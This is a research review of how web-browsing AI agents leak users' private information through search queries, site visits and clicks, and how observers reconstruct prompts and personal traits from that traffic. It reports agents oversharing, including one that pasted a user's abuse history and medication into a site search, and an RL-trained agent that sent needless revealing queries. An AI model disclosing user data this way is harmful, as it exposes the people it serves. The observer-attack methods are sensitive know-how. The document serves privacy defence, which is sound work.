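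Training an agent only to succeed at its task made it leak more. Gurung and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts. The trained agent solved more chains, partly because it searched almost twice as often, and each additional query gave the adversary more information. A company that trains an agent only to find answers may therefore unintentionally make it leak more.

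Many of the revealing queries in the published samples were also pointless. One question asked in which month MediConn had finished moving 70% of its systems to the cloud. Only the company's own files contained the answer, and the agent could have answered from them. Instead, the agent trained for success overshared by searching the web with the company's name, the percentage and the quarter in the query.

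### A penalty in two parts

Training an agent for privacy requires scoring its queries for leakage thousands of times, which would be too expensive with a large model. The researchers therefore had StepFun-3.5-Flash label more than 26,000 lists of queries as leaking or not, and trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B to predict the labels. Given a list of queries and the private facts at stake, this classifier estimates the probability P that the queries leak. On lists it hadn't seen, it caught 76.3% of the leaks, and 62.5% of the lists it flagged did leak.

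The agent sends its web queries in batches. After each batch, the training computes two costs:

- Direct cost = max(0, P(this batch) − 0.5)
- Mosaic cost = max(0, P(recent batches with this one) − max(P(recent batches without it), 0.5))

The direct term depends on how revealing the batch is by itself, and the mosaic term on how much it adds to what the adversary could already infer. The penalty is the larger of the two. Subtracting 0.5 means that the agent is not penalized for queries that the classifier rates as more likely harmless than not.

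Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the Lee's Market queries about traffic growth score 0.3 and the later query containing "15%" scores 0.1. Neither has a direct cost. But if the classifier gives the combination 0.9, the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the agent incurs it for the later query, which revealed the secret when combined with the earlier ones. Now suppose an agent has already leaked the secret and sends another batch that states it outright. The new batch adds almost nothing to what the adversary knows, so its mosaic cost is close to zero, but its direct cost still discourages the agent from stating secrets in its queries.

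Both parts of the penalty mattered. An agent trained with only the direct penalty leaked in 15.1% of runs, and one penalized only for what a batch revealed in combination with others leaked in 14.5%. With the combined penalty, the agent leaked in 6.5% of runs. All three agents solved about the same number of chains.

The penalty is also fairly mild. It cannot exceed 0.5, while the agent earns 1.25 for a search that finds the right document and 0.25 for one that looks in the right place without finding it. If only a revealing query would find the document, the agent still gets a higher reward by sending it. The penalty mostly removes details the agent didn't need, which may explain why protecting privacy reduced its success so little.

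After training, the share of the agent's web queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. For example, the untrained agent searched for MediConn's cloud migration by name, while the trained one searched for "healthcare technology cloud migration trends 2024-2025". The trained agent leaked much less even though it sent more queries.

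The researchers repeated the training on two other small models. OLMo-3-7B behaved much like Qwen, with leakage rising from 25.9% to 43.9% under training for success and falling to 9.0% under privacy-aware training. Gemma-3-4B started at only 0.7% because it almost never searched the web, and it solved only 7.4% of the chains. Privacy-aware training taught it to search, and its leakage rose to 3.7%.

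### Removing names before a query leaves

A simpler protection, which needs no training, is a program that searches each outgoing query for named entities, such as companies, people, places, dates and amounts, and deletes them. Gurung and colleagues tested a filter that deletes the company's name and any entity the agent has already met in the company's files, and a stricter one that deletes every named entity. The milder filter cut the untrained agent's leakage by about two thirds without lowering its success rate, which is probably the best trade-off in the study. The strict filter reduced leakage further but lowered the success rate by five to seven percentage points.

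This works well for company secrets, which usually consist of a name attached to a number, but personal secrets often take other forms. In the query "IVF over 40 total cost under £5,000 Leeds", a strict filter would probably delete the city and the sum, which the agent needs to find a suitable clinic nearby. It might well leave "IVF", because the language tool that the researchers used has categories for places and amounts but none for medical treatments. The search would be less useful, and the most sensitive word would still go to the search provider. An agent might instead send decoy queries to mislead an observer, but the observer would still receive the real query among them.

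### A stronger observer finds more

StepFun-3.5-Flash was both adversary and judge in these results, and it had also labelled the data that taught the agent what to avoid, so the agent might have learned to evade only that model. To check, Gurung and colleagues gave the queries from 100 of the test chains to Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was not used in the training.

| Version of the agent | Private facts leaked (StepFun) | Private facts leaked (Opus 4.7) | Research intent leaked (StepFun) | Research intent leaked (Opus 4.7) |
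|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained for success only | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

When Opus took over both the guessing and the judging, measured leakage rose in every version, but privacy-aware training still cut the leakage of private facts by nearly three quarters. Part of the increase may reflect more generous grading.

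The results for research intent were much worse. Even after privacy-aware training, Opus could tell what the agent was researching in three quarters of the runs. The training penalised queries that revealed private facts but did not directly penalise those that revealed the research question. The question may matter less than the facts to a company, but it is usually what someone looking for a fertility clinic, or asking about a symptom or a divorce, wants to keep secret. The 6.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well this training would protect such people.

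Several features of the experiment probably make the leakage rates higher than an observer would achieve in ordinary use. The researchers told the model that wrote the questions to encourage searches containing private values, and they discarded a question if none of a few trial searches for it contained the linking fact. Their adversary saw every query from one task, with no other users' queries mixed in. It was also allowed up to two claims for each question in a chain, and one correct claim was enough to count as a leak. Chains average 3.4 questions, so the adversary could make about seven claims per chain, and a real observer would have no judge to identify the correct one.

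It is also unclear how far the results carry over to other agents. The researchers tested one agent design, and the models they trained were small, with at most seven billion parameters. All the documents came from three synthetic companies, and the final test used only one of them. The ranking of the different kinds of training seems fairly solid, since it held for both judges, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

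### Prompts in other people's search reports

Website owners can also see some search queries through Google Search Console, a free tool that lists searches where their site appeared in the results, even if nobody clicked on it. These queries are normally short phrases, but in September 2025 some owners noticed whole paragraphs that read like messages to a chatbot.

Jason Packer, who runs the analytics firm Quantable, counted about 200 ChatGPT prompts in one site's Google Search Console reports. According to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, some were very personal, and all began with the address of a ChatGPT page. TechSpot reported that Packer and Slobodan Manić, a web consultant, found a version of ChatGPT's prompt box that made the system search the web for almost every prompt, and concluded that a bug in the box was adding the page's address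 to the front of the search. Google split the address into ordinary words, including "openai" and "chatgpt". Sites that ranked highly for those words appeared in the results, so their owners received the prompts.

Packer and Manić inferred that the entries were real users' prompts, and that ChatGPT had sent them through Google's ordinary public search. Packer reasoned that searches made over a private connection would not appear in Search Console. If so, OpenAI was scraping Google, that is, automatically collecting results from its public search pages. Packer thought the evidence was strong but not certain. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* also found some overlap between ChatGPT's results and Google's for the same queries, though two good search engines often find the same pages.

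OpenAI said it knew of the problem and had fixed an error that temporarily affected how it routed a "small number of search queries", as quoted in BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*. It did not confirm that the entries were users' prompts, say whether it was scraping Google, or give the number of users affected. Packer and Manić could not tell whether the fix stopped every leak of this kind or only the one connected with the faulty prompt box. Search Engine Land's *How to see AI search prompts inside Google Search Console* later treated the affair as confirmation that ChatGPT queries reach these reports, which goes further than OpenAI did.

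If Packer and Manić were right, the failure occurred when ChatGPT turned prompts into search queries. Packer supposed that it had searched for the whole prompt instead of picking out a few words. The users had not pressed a share button or visited the sites that received their words, and they could not delete the entries because the reports belonged to strangers. Removing account details would not have protected anyone whose prompt contained their own name.

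Search Console can also show words from a chat when it is working as intended. Google's AI Mode answers searches as a conversation. In August 2026, Anastasia Kourou, who works in search marketing, posted a screenshot of a report listing the queries "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* (2026) reports that John Mueller of Google pointed to the company's documentation. Google counts each follow-up in AI Mode as a new search and includes AI Mode in the general report. The separate AI report Google launched in June does not list queries, so the conversations show up only among the ordinary searches.

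Later that month, *Yes, Go On* (Suganthan, 2026) searched 16 months of one site's reports for queries that looked like conversation and found 1,127. One read "you didnt give me the link", apparently a user's complaint to the AI. Bare replies such as "yes" and "sure" first appeared in December 2025 and became regular in March 2026. Many of the other queries came from software. One was an agent's complete instructions for finding the weather in Dubai, which Google had recorded well over a thousand times. Suganthan sorted queries by their wording, so some may be ordinary searches by people who write to Google as they would to a chatbot.

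Google limits what site owners can see by withholding the text of rare queries. On Suganthan's site, 57.7% of appearances in search results over 59 days had no query attached. This filter should hide most personal messages, since few people phrase a problem in exactly the same way, but it didn't hide the prompts that Packer found. It also protects users from site owners but not from Google, which still has the full text.

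Microsoft has gone further by giving site owners a list of such queries. In June 2026, Bing's equivalent of Search Console began to show "grounding queries", the searches an AI system makes to find sources for its answer, according to Seer Interactive's *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026). Seer, a marketing agency, advised readers to use the list to improve their pages. A clinic that does this could learn what people ask AI systems about fertility treatment, in the AI's wording, without a visit from any of them.

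OpenAI offers business customers of ChatGPT an "offline" search, which uses pages that OpenAI has already collected instead of searching the live web. OpenAI says this reduces the chance of a query reaching an outside search provider but does not remove all risk, and it advises against relying on the results when a source must be current. OpenAI still receives the queries, but it already has the user's prompt.

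## Which sites the agent visits

The user's internet provider normally can't read an agent's search queries, but it can see the names of the sites the agent opens next. Jeong and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) tried to reconstruct users' prompts from those names.

An agent's domain trace is the time-ordered list of the names of the sites it contacts during a task. The trace reveals the prompt only if the prompt determines which sites the agent visits, the observer sees their names, and the observer can learn which names go with which prompts. Each condition holds to some extent, and the study's numbers depend on that extent.

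### From the prompt to the sites

An agent picks sites from search results, which depend on its queries, and its queries depend on the prompt. An observer can infer what the prompt was about as long as different prompts lead to recognisably different sites, even if the agent doesn't visit the same sites every time it gets the same prompt.

Jeong and colleagues published some of their traces with the prompts behind them, and the site names reveal much more about the prompt in some traces than in others. When one user wanted a dehumidifier that was good value for money, the agent visited sites including Aire Serv, a heating and air-conditioning company, and Sylvane, a shop that sells dehumidifiers. An observer could come close to the prompt from these names alone. When another user asked about traditional Swahili dishes and their ingredients, the sites included Africa Geographic, Ukuri Travel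 and Lingua Fonica, whose names suggest Africa, travel and perhaps languages, but not food.

An agent that answers from memory leaves no domain trace. To avoid this, the researchers told two of their agents to open at least five pages before answering. They left out larger open models such as Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1, partly because these often skipped the web search. They also rewrote prompts that were too vague to produce much browsing. The experiment therefore measures what browsing reveals when the agent has a detailed question and does browse. If a user asks what a hormone does, the agent may answer from memory and reveal nothing to the access provider. A request for this month's clinic prices will almost certainly reveal something, because no model has those in memory.

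### What the observer records

The study's attack applies only to local agents and assumes a passive observer, one that records traffic without altering or decrypting it. The observer could be an access provider, a DNS resolver, a VPN company, a web proxy, or the firewall of an employer or a government. For each connection, it records the site's name, the time to the millisecond and the number of bytes.

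Jeong and colleagues tried to keep only the names relevant to the task. They removed well-known advertising and analytics services and ignored transfers smaller than 7 kilobytes, which rarely came from pages the agent was reading. They call this the simplest plausible filter, so a determined observer could probably do better.

Content delivery networks and encrypted lookups may hide some names from the observer, but *SkillWatermark* (2026) and *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) describe attacks that use the size and direction of encrypted packets, or similar metadata, instead of names.

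For GPT Researcher, the open-source agent behind the study's main figures, the researchers took the site names from the agent's log of the pages it opens. For Browser-Use, they took them from the browser's history. Only AutoGen, the third open-source agent, produced a record of every network request, including those for advertisements and trackers. An access provider's record would look more like AutoGen's.

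### Learning from the observer's own runs

An observer can learn which sites an agent visits for which prompts without seeing any real user's prompts. The observer can install the same agent, give it test prompts and record the sites the agent visits. Each run yields a prompt and the trace it produced.

Jeong and colleagues imitated this with three public collections of 50, 60 and 53 questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running American programme for testing search systems. The questions cover subjects such as travel, health and education. They set aside 20 questions from each collection for testing and used the rest as the observer's own. GPT Researcher visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per question, depending on the collection, and opened about twice as many pages as domains.

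They then showed a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, five examples, each a list of sites followed by the prompt behind it. They gave it a new list and asked it to write the prompt that most plausibly caused it. This technique, called in-context learning, leaves the model itself unchanged. The observer can instead fine-tune the model by training it further on its own pairs of site lists and prompts. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning did worse than the five examples on every measure, and the researchers suspected that the small training set had too little variety.

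The examples may not have taught the model much about sites. Examples whose traces resembled the new one helped no more than examples picked at random, and fifteen examples were no better than five. With no examples, the model still did fairly well, presumably because it already knew what a dehumidifier shop or a fertility regulator is. The examples may mainly have shown it how TREC questions are phrased.

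An observer may not need to run the agent, so the attack takes less effort than the argument about learned pairs implies. But a real observer may do worse than the one in the study, which had examples from the same collections as the test questions. A real observer would not know how a particular user tends to phrase things.

### Scoring a reconstructed prompt

A reconstructed prompt can expose the user even if it shares hardly any words with the original. In an example from Jeong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain, and the observer reconstructs this as a question about how work visas differ across southern Europe. The two prompts score low on a standard measure of text similarity, but an agent would visit many of the same government sites for both.

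OBELS, the score that the researchers devised for such cases, compares what the two prompts would make an agent do. A language model first breaks each prompt into triplets of an intent (such as learn, compare, plan or book), a type of source and a specific subject. GPT-4 then compares the two sets of triplets and gives four scores between 0 and 1:

- Functional equivalence: do the prompts have the same kind of goal?
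- Domain-type equivalence: do they call for the same kind of source, such as a travel agency or a health database?
- Semantic equivalence: do they concern the same things, even under different names? The side effects of Prozac match adverse reactions to fluoxetine, because fluoxetine is the drug in Prozac.
- Entity granularity tolerance: if one prompt is more specific than the other, as with "Rome and Venice" and "Italy", is the difference small enough to preserve the meaning?

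On this scale, 0.8 means very similar, 0.5 somewhat related and 0.2 weakly related.

The user asked the IVF agent for a clinic near Leeds that treats patients over 40 for under £5,000. Suppose an observer guesses that the user wants to compare fertility clinics in Yorkshire. To use invented scores, the guess might get about 0.8 for function, because comparing clinics is close to choosing one, and 1.0 for type of source. It might get only 0.5 for semantics, because it omits the age and the budget, and 0.7 for granularity, because Yorkshire includes Leeds but is less specific. Even this partly correct guess reveals that somebody in the household is looking into fertility treatment.

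### What the observer recovered

The table gives the main results. Unless noted otherwise, each row uses five worked examples and the TREC Session 2014 questions. GPT-4o made the guesses. The last column comes from a simpler test, in which a language model judged directly whether the two prompts described the same task.

| Agent, and what the observer had | Function | Source type | Meaning | Granularity | Same task? |
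|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, site names | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 | 0.415 |
| Same, no worked examples | 0.665 | 0.630 | 0.465 | 0.615 | 0.295 |
| Same, names and times | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.525 | 0.640 | 0.455 |
| Same, full page addresses | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.620 | 0.695 | 0.600 |
| Same, names only, Dynamic Domain questions | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.430 | 0.545 | 0.190 |
| AutoGen, site names | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.495 | 0.225 |
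| Browser-Use, site names | 0.540 | 0.590 | 0.390 | 0.485 | 0.240 |

Jeong and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that the attack recovers over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. This figure is an average similarity score, not the share of prompts that the observer reconstructed.

The observer identified the kind of task and the kind of source much better than the subject itself, as one would expect from site names. A clinic's name shows that the agent wanted a clinic, but the conditions that the user set, such as an age or a price, are usually on the pages. Full addresses reveal more of these conditions, because a path may include words such as "ivf-over-40", and they raised the semantic score by 0.1 and the direct judgement by almost 0.2. An access provider can't see full addresses, but a company firewall that decrypts its employees' traffic can, as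 can malicious software that reads the browser's history. The observer did about as well with 60% of the addresses as with all of them.

Adding visit times did not consistently improve the scores. Two scores went down, two stayed about the same, and the direct judgement went up slightly. The names apparently carried nearly all the information the observer could use, at least when a language model read the times as text.

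Agents that read more widely leaked more. Jeong and colleagues attribute GPT Researcher's high scores to the number and variety of sites it visits, and the two agents that browse less scored about 0.2 lower on function. AutoGen's scores are especially informative because its record includes all the advertisements and trackers, which makes it the most realistic. That noise is probably not the main reason AutoGen leaked less, because Browser-Use scored about the same from a clean browsing history. Narrower browsing is a more likely reason, so a careful research agent probably exposes its user more than a hasty one.

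Changing the model inside the agent made little difference. GPT Researcher scored 0.770 for function with OpenAI's models and 0.735 with open models that a user could host at home. Running the model at home therefore does little to stop this leak.

The observer doesn't need an expensive model either. Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, scored 0.695 for function and 0.475 for meaning. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 0.765 and 0.570. Much stronger models exist now, and a stronger observer did find more in search queries, but the modest gain here suggests that the site names limit the guesses more than the model does.

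### How much the scores prove

The study gives no chance level, so a reader can't tell directly how much of the 0.770 comes from the trace. Most TREC questions are requests for information, so two unrelated ones may well share an intent such as "learn". The grader is also instructed to be generous about partial matches. A blind guess would therefore earn some credit.

When the researchers cut the trace to 2% of the sites, which leaves one or two names, the score was still 0.345 for function and 0.410 for source type. Blind guessing probably scores no higher than that. If so, the full trace roughly doubles the score for function and adds less to the others, so the leak is real but smaller than the raw scores suggest.

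The attack does worse on the direct judgement. On that scale, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean that the prompts share a general topic with some important drift, and scores from 0.1 to 0.4 mean that they are only loosely connected and the task probably wouldn't work the same way. The best agent averaged 0.415, barely above the lower band, even though the judge was told to be lenient. On the Dynamic Domain questions, it averaged 0.190. Jeong and colleagues designed OBELS because they considered such judgements hard to interpret, and they are right that a guess can do harm even if a detail is wrong. Still, the low averages suggest that the observer recovers much less than the user's exact prompt.

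An average score also doesn't show how accuracy varies between prompts. A semantic score of 0.52 could come from 20 prompts that the observer got half right, or from ten that it got almost exactly right and ten that it missed, which would be much worse for the first ten users. Even a half-right guess can be harmful, because the type of source alone may reveal that someone is looking into fertility treatment or bankruptcy.

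Each test set has only 20 prompts. If individual prompt scores typically vary by about 0.25 around the average, the average is uncertain by about 0.25/√20, or 0.06. Differences of a few hundredths, like those between the open and OpenAI models or between results with and without times, are therefore too small to mean much. In one comparison, an observer with 60% of the page addresses scored higher for function than one with all of them (0.820 against 0.810), which must be noise. The gaps between GPT Researcher and the other agents, and between names and full addresses in the direct judgement, are large enough to take seriously.

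Each trace in the test also contained visits from only one prompt. An access provider sees traffic from a household's phones, televisions and laptops at once, and would have to work out which connections belong to the agent and where each task begins and ends. An agent's burst of visits may make this fairly easy when the rest of the household is quiet. Two agents working at the same time would be harder to separate. When the researchers mixed in the sites from a single decoy prompt, the score for function fell to 0.610.

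### A week of browsing and 32 traits

An access provider sees the same connection day after day, so it can easily link sessions. Jeong and colleagues tested what a week of an agent's traffic would reveal about its user. They used invented people from PERSONA, a public dataset that describes each person by 32 traits. These traits are demographic (such as age and religion), occupational, psychographic (political views and personality) and behavioural (such as mannerisms and favourite pastimes).

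For each of 35 people, the researchers chose five traits at random and had GPT-4o write three to five prompts for each of seven sessions. GPT-4o had to work each chosen trait into at least one prompt, openly or by implication. AutoGen then ran the prompts. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three worked examples and the sites one person's agent had visited, and told it to guess as many of the 32 traits as possible, even on weak evidence.

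One of the worked examples describes a 34-year-old shuttle driver who was born in Bulgaria, became an American citizen and votes Democrat. The sites the agent visited included those of the US immigration service and the Democratic Party in San Diego, and several for the taxi and limousine trade. An observer could infer the driver's job, politics and interest in citizenship almost directly from the site names. Nothing in the list points to Bulgaria, and there is only a very vague clue to the driver's age.

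Each trait is again scored from 0 to 1. For age, the score falls in proportion to the error and reaches zero at 30 years, so a guess that is six years out scores 0.8. Income works the same way, with zero at an error of $200,000. Sex and marital status need an exact match, and a job description is scored by how similar the text is. The researchers counted a trait as well recovered if it scored above 0.7, so an income guess that is $50,000 out still counts.

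| Trait | Average score |
|---|---|
| Health insurance | 0.98 |
| Veteran status | 0.90 |
| Employment status | 0.88 |
| Household language | 0.86 |
| Marital status, sex, race, religion, household type | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Political views, citizenship, education, children, place of birth, income | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| Behavioural traits, on average | 0.46 |

After three sessions, the observer usually recovered 6 to 10 traits well. After seven, it recovered 12 to 14 well for most people, and 19 for the most exposed. The averages for each group of traits rose by only 0.05 to 0.08, so much of the increase in the number probably came from traits that moved from just under 0.7 to just over it.

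The trait at the top of the table is also the easiest to guess without seeing any traffic. More than nine in ten Americans have health insurance, and about 94% of American adults are not veterans. If the invented people resemble the population, an observer who always answered "insured" and "not a veteran" would score above 0.9 on both. The worked examples fit this pattern, since every person in them whose insurance or veteran status appears is an insured non-veteran. Household language has the same problem to a lesser degree, since most American households speak only English. A score is evidence of leakage only to the extent that it exceeds the score from always giving the most common answer, and the study doesn't report that baseline.

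The results for religion and politics are more convincing, because no single guess would be right for nearly everybody and the sites of churches and political parties are direct evidence of the trait. But the researchers chose the traits that GPT-4o wrote into the prompts. Those traits typically scored above 0.7, while traits they hadn't chosen often scored only a little over 0.5. Real people do ask agents about their own religion, job or illness, but they may do so less reliably than a model instructed to mention five traits in a week.

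The published averages are also inconsistent. The table lists 13 of the 16 demographic traits, each with a score of at least 0.66. Based on those scores, the average for all 16 should be at least 0.6, but the reported average is 0.45. Perhaps one calculation counts the traits that the model didn't guess as zeros and the other leaves them out. Until this is resolved, the scores for individual traits are best read as a rough ranking.

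### A retest with newer agents

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues reran the attack as a baseline for their own, which uses planted links. They tested it on four agents, Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research, each running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in turn. Jeong and colleagues had tested none of these agents or models. The observer received the sites, times and sizes, with advertising and tracking services removed. Removing them shortened the average trace from 58 entries to 40. As in the original attack, a language model made the guesses, using five worked examples.

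The agents worked on two kinds of task. The first consisted of 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The second came from TREC iKAT, a collection of conversations in which 26 invented people, each with a written profile, ask an assistant a series of connected questions. These 378 questions cover subjects such as finding a university or living more healthily.

The attack's F1 score was 0.73 on the StackExchange questions and 0.08 on the iKAT conversations. On StackExchange, the observer only had to identify which of eight broad subjects, such as health, finance or legal and public affairs, a question belonged to. On iKAT, it had to infer groups of personal traits from a whole conversation. Neither score measures the same thing as OBELS, and the similarity between this 0.73 and the 73% that Jeong and colleagues reported is a coincidence.

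The StackExchange result supports the claim that site names reveal what a question is about. The test used newer agents and models and questions from a different source, and 0.73 is far above the roughly one in eight expected from guessing at random among eight groups. The result does not show whether the observer could reconstruct the details.

The score of 0.08 means that the attack almost completely failed to recover the personal traits. One possible reason is that the iKAT questions were not written to reveal them. One of the people is 26, lives in the Netherlands, has a computer science degree from Tilburg and works as a web developer. This person asks for help finding a master's programme and then about tuition fees in Delft and Eindhoven. Visits to the sites of two Dutch universities would suggest the country and perhaps the subject, but not the age or the job.

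The scoring may also have played a part. Jeong and colleagues told their model to guess as many traits as possible, and their score averages how close the guesses are. If Liang and colleagues kept that instruction, the model would have made many wrong guesses, which lower an F1 score. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting the attack to their setup may have made it less effective. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

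Even so, the conversations did contain personal information, since the researchers' own attack recovered facts from the same people's profiles with an F1 score of 0.80, at least where the agent followed the planted links. The agents' choices evidently depended on who the user was, but an observer who sees only the names of ordinary sites learns much less about the user than an attacker who plants the links. The evidence that domain traces reveal personal traits therefore comes mainly from prompts that researchers wrote to contain those traits. There is considerably better evidence that the traces reveal the subject of a single question, since both studies found this.

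## What a website learns from the agent's typing and clicks

In the IVF example, the access provider sees only that the agent opened a clinic's site, while the clinic sees what the agent did there, including its search terms, the filters it set and the links it clicked. A click can reveal a private fact that the agent never typed. The clinic can also record typing rhythm and mouse movements, but these help to identify the agent more than its user.

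### Typed or clicked, stated or implied

Roh and colleagues classify oversharing by channel and by directness. Content oversharing happens through the text an agent types, and behavioural oversharing through what it clicks, filters or scrolls through. Either is explicit if the private fact appears word for word and implicit if someone has to infer it. The table applies these categories to the divorced user who wants affordable glucose test strips.

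| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" | Types "blood glucose for single mom" |
| Behaviour | Clicks a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers |

A program that scans the agent's typing for the word "divorced" would catch only the top left case.

Roh and colleagues judge all four by contextual integrity, the theory from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of its setting, such as a clinic or a family, even if the information isn't secret.

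The theory of contextual integrity is hard to apply to clicks, as Nissenbaum (2019) acknowledged in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. A single mouse click seems to have no meaning, so no norm covers it, yet companies infer meaningful facts from clicks. Most people could say whether a shop should know about their divorce, but few would have a view on whether it should know which products an agent scrolled past, even if the scrolling reveals the divorce.

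### Oversharing on Amazon and eBay

To measure this, Roh and colleagues generated ten facts about an invented shopper for each shopping task and sorted them by hand into those the task needed and those it didn't. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the facts up as a chat, a forwarded email or a plain request. With 30 shoppers per style on each site, this made 180 tasks. They ran each task on two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, making 1,080 runs on the live sites. OpenAI has since superseded all three models.

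The agents overshared in every combination of framework, model and site. The table counts the explicit cases.

| Framework and model | Amazon, behaviour | Amazon, typed | eBay, behaviour | eBay, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use, GPT-4o | 905 | 182 | 28 | 58 |
| Browser-Use, o3 | 302 | 181 | 168 | 31 |
| Browser-Use, o4-mini | 674 | 382 | 220 | 12 |
| AutoGen, GPT-4o | 223 | 4 | 342 | 46 |
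| AutoGen, o3 | 78 | 17 | 81 | 8 |
| AutoGen, o4-mini | 198 | 16 | 87 | 12 |

Roh and colleagues summarise their results as behaviour leaking five times as often as text, but that ratio comes from one combination, GPT-4o with Browser-Use on Amazon (905 against 182). Across all twelve combinations, the totals are 3,306 against 949, or about 3.5 to one. Behaviour leaked more often than text in every combination except the same agent on eBay, which leaked twice as often through text as through behaviour.

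Implicit cases narrow the gap between behaviour and text further, because most of them were typed. Roh and colleagues published these counts only for Browser-Use, which had a total of 487 implicit cases in text and 132 in behaviour. Across all four kinds of oversharing, Browser-Use leaked through behaviour about 1.8 times as often as through text. A privacy filter that reads only what an agent types would therefore miss a large share of the leaks, but probably not five sixths of them.

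### Doubts about the counts

Some of the cases hardly look like privacy failures. In one published request, the user writes "I really want test strips with Bluetooth connectivity", and the researchers classify this wish as irrelevant to the task. They therefore count an agent's click on a Bluetooth product as oversharing, although a human assistant would probably have clicked on it too. In the total, this click has the same weight as one that reveals a divorce.

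In a sample of search queries that Roh and colleagues compared, the models left out unneeded health information and mostly added preferences. o3 searched for cleaning refills in "lavender or eucalyptus" for a user who had only mentioned the scents. Such shopping preferences may make up much of the total. They still help a shop build a profile, but few users would consider them secret.

The other doubt concerns the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, which read each step of each run and listed the violations. (Roh and colleagues say they found explicit cases by matching words, but their published instructions to the model cover all four kinds.) The judge's input included the agent's memory and its stated next goal, neither of which a shop can see. If the memory mentioned the divorce while the agent clicked on ordinary test strips, the judge might have counted a leak even though the shop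 learned nothing about the divorce. The researchers don't report checking the judge against human raters.

Some model judges mostly agree with people about what counts as a leak. *AgentCIScope* (2026), another test of what agents disclose, compared its model judge with human annotators on 50 tasks, and the two agreed on 92% of them about whether anything had leaked. The paper attributes this partly to precise rules about what the agent could share. In *CI-Work* (2026), which covers agents in companies, the judge matched the majority view of three people 88% of the time. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, it missed something that the people noticed, so it undercounted leaks.

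However, *PrivacyAlign (2026)* found that leading models disagree substantially about what counts as a leak unless their input includes human judgements of the same case. GPT-4o-mini had a list of the facts to look for, which should have helped with the explicit cases. Its implicit counts are much less certain because they depend on its judgement of what an observer could infer.

### Warning the agent, or telling it less

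When Roh and colleagues instructed the agent to be careful not to use irrelevant information, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect the instruction drew the model's attention to the facts it was supposed to ignore. They tested it on only 13 shoppers, with one model on one site, so the result shows that a vague warning can fail, but not that warnings usually backfire.

More specific instructions have worked much better, at least for text. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 newer agents on everyday tasks in a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and other apps. The agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of the scenarios on average, although the researchers had selected scenarios that tended to provoke this. They then tried three sets of instructions on three of the agents. One set required the agent, before writing anything, to name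 the recipient and what that recipient could properly know. Leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The other two sets did almost as well.

These tests scored messages, notes and calendar entries, which have an obvious recipient. An agent choosing a filter in an online shop has no obvious recipient, and it may not see the click as sharing information with anyone.

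Roh and colleagues got better results by removing the irrelevant facts before the agent saw them. The largest of twelve changes in task success was a gain of 17.9 percentage points, from 82.1% to 100%, for Browser-Use on Amazon with requests written as chats. The other eleven ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 10.7. The 82.1% matches o4-mini's success on 23 of 28 tasks, so the largest gain seems to come from five more successes. With Browser-Use, moreover, the agent's own model decided whether the task had succeeded.

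Still, it is plausible that withholding irrelevant facts helps the agent. The published requests contain many conflicting wishes, such as a taste for premium brands and a need for the cheapest strips, and an agent that sees only the need has fewer conflicts to resolve. But outside an experiment, somebody has to decide which facts are irrelevant before the agent has seen the website. In the IVF example, the user's age might look irrelevant until a clinic's page mentions an age limit.

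Commercial browser agents differ a great deal in how much they disclose. In September 2025, according to Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, Roh and colleagues gave ten such requests to three of them. Perplexity's Comet pasted large parts of the user's conversation into search boxes. When a user asked it to find a trauma therapist through *Psychology Today*, it put an entire forwarded email into the site's search, including the user's name, history of abuse, medication and employer. OpenAI's Atlas, which has since closed, and the agent in the Brave browser typed short queries and disclosed nothing irrelevant. The pasted email would be a failure under any scoring method, but the ranking needs an independent test, because three of the four researchers were working for Brave, one as an intern, and they inspected the products by hand.

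### How much one choice reveals

Suppose the clinic's site has four pages on success rates, for patients under 35, from 35 to 37, from 38 to 40 and over 40. An agent working for a 42-year-old will probably open the last one. If the four groups are equally common among visitors and agents always open the matching page, the clinic learns log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the user's age. In general, a choice among k links that match k different needs reveals up to log₂ k bits.

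The real figure is usually lower, because some groups are more common than others and agents sometimes choose for reasons unrelated to the user. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) found that agents, like people, are more likely to click on items near the top of a page, so their clicks partly reflect the page's layout.

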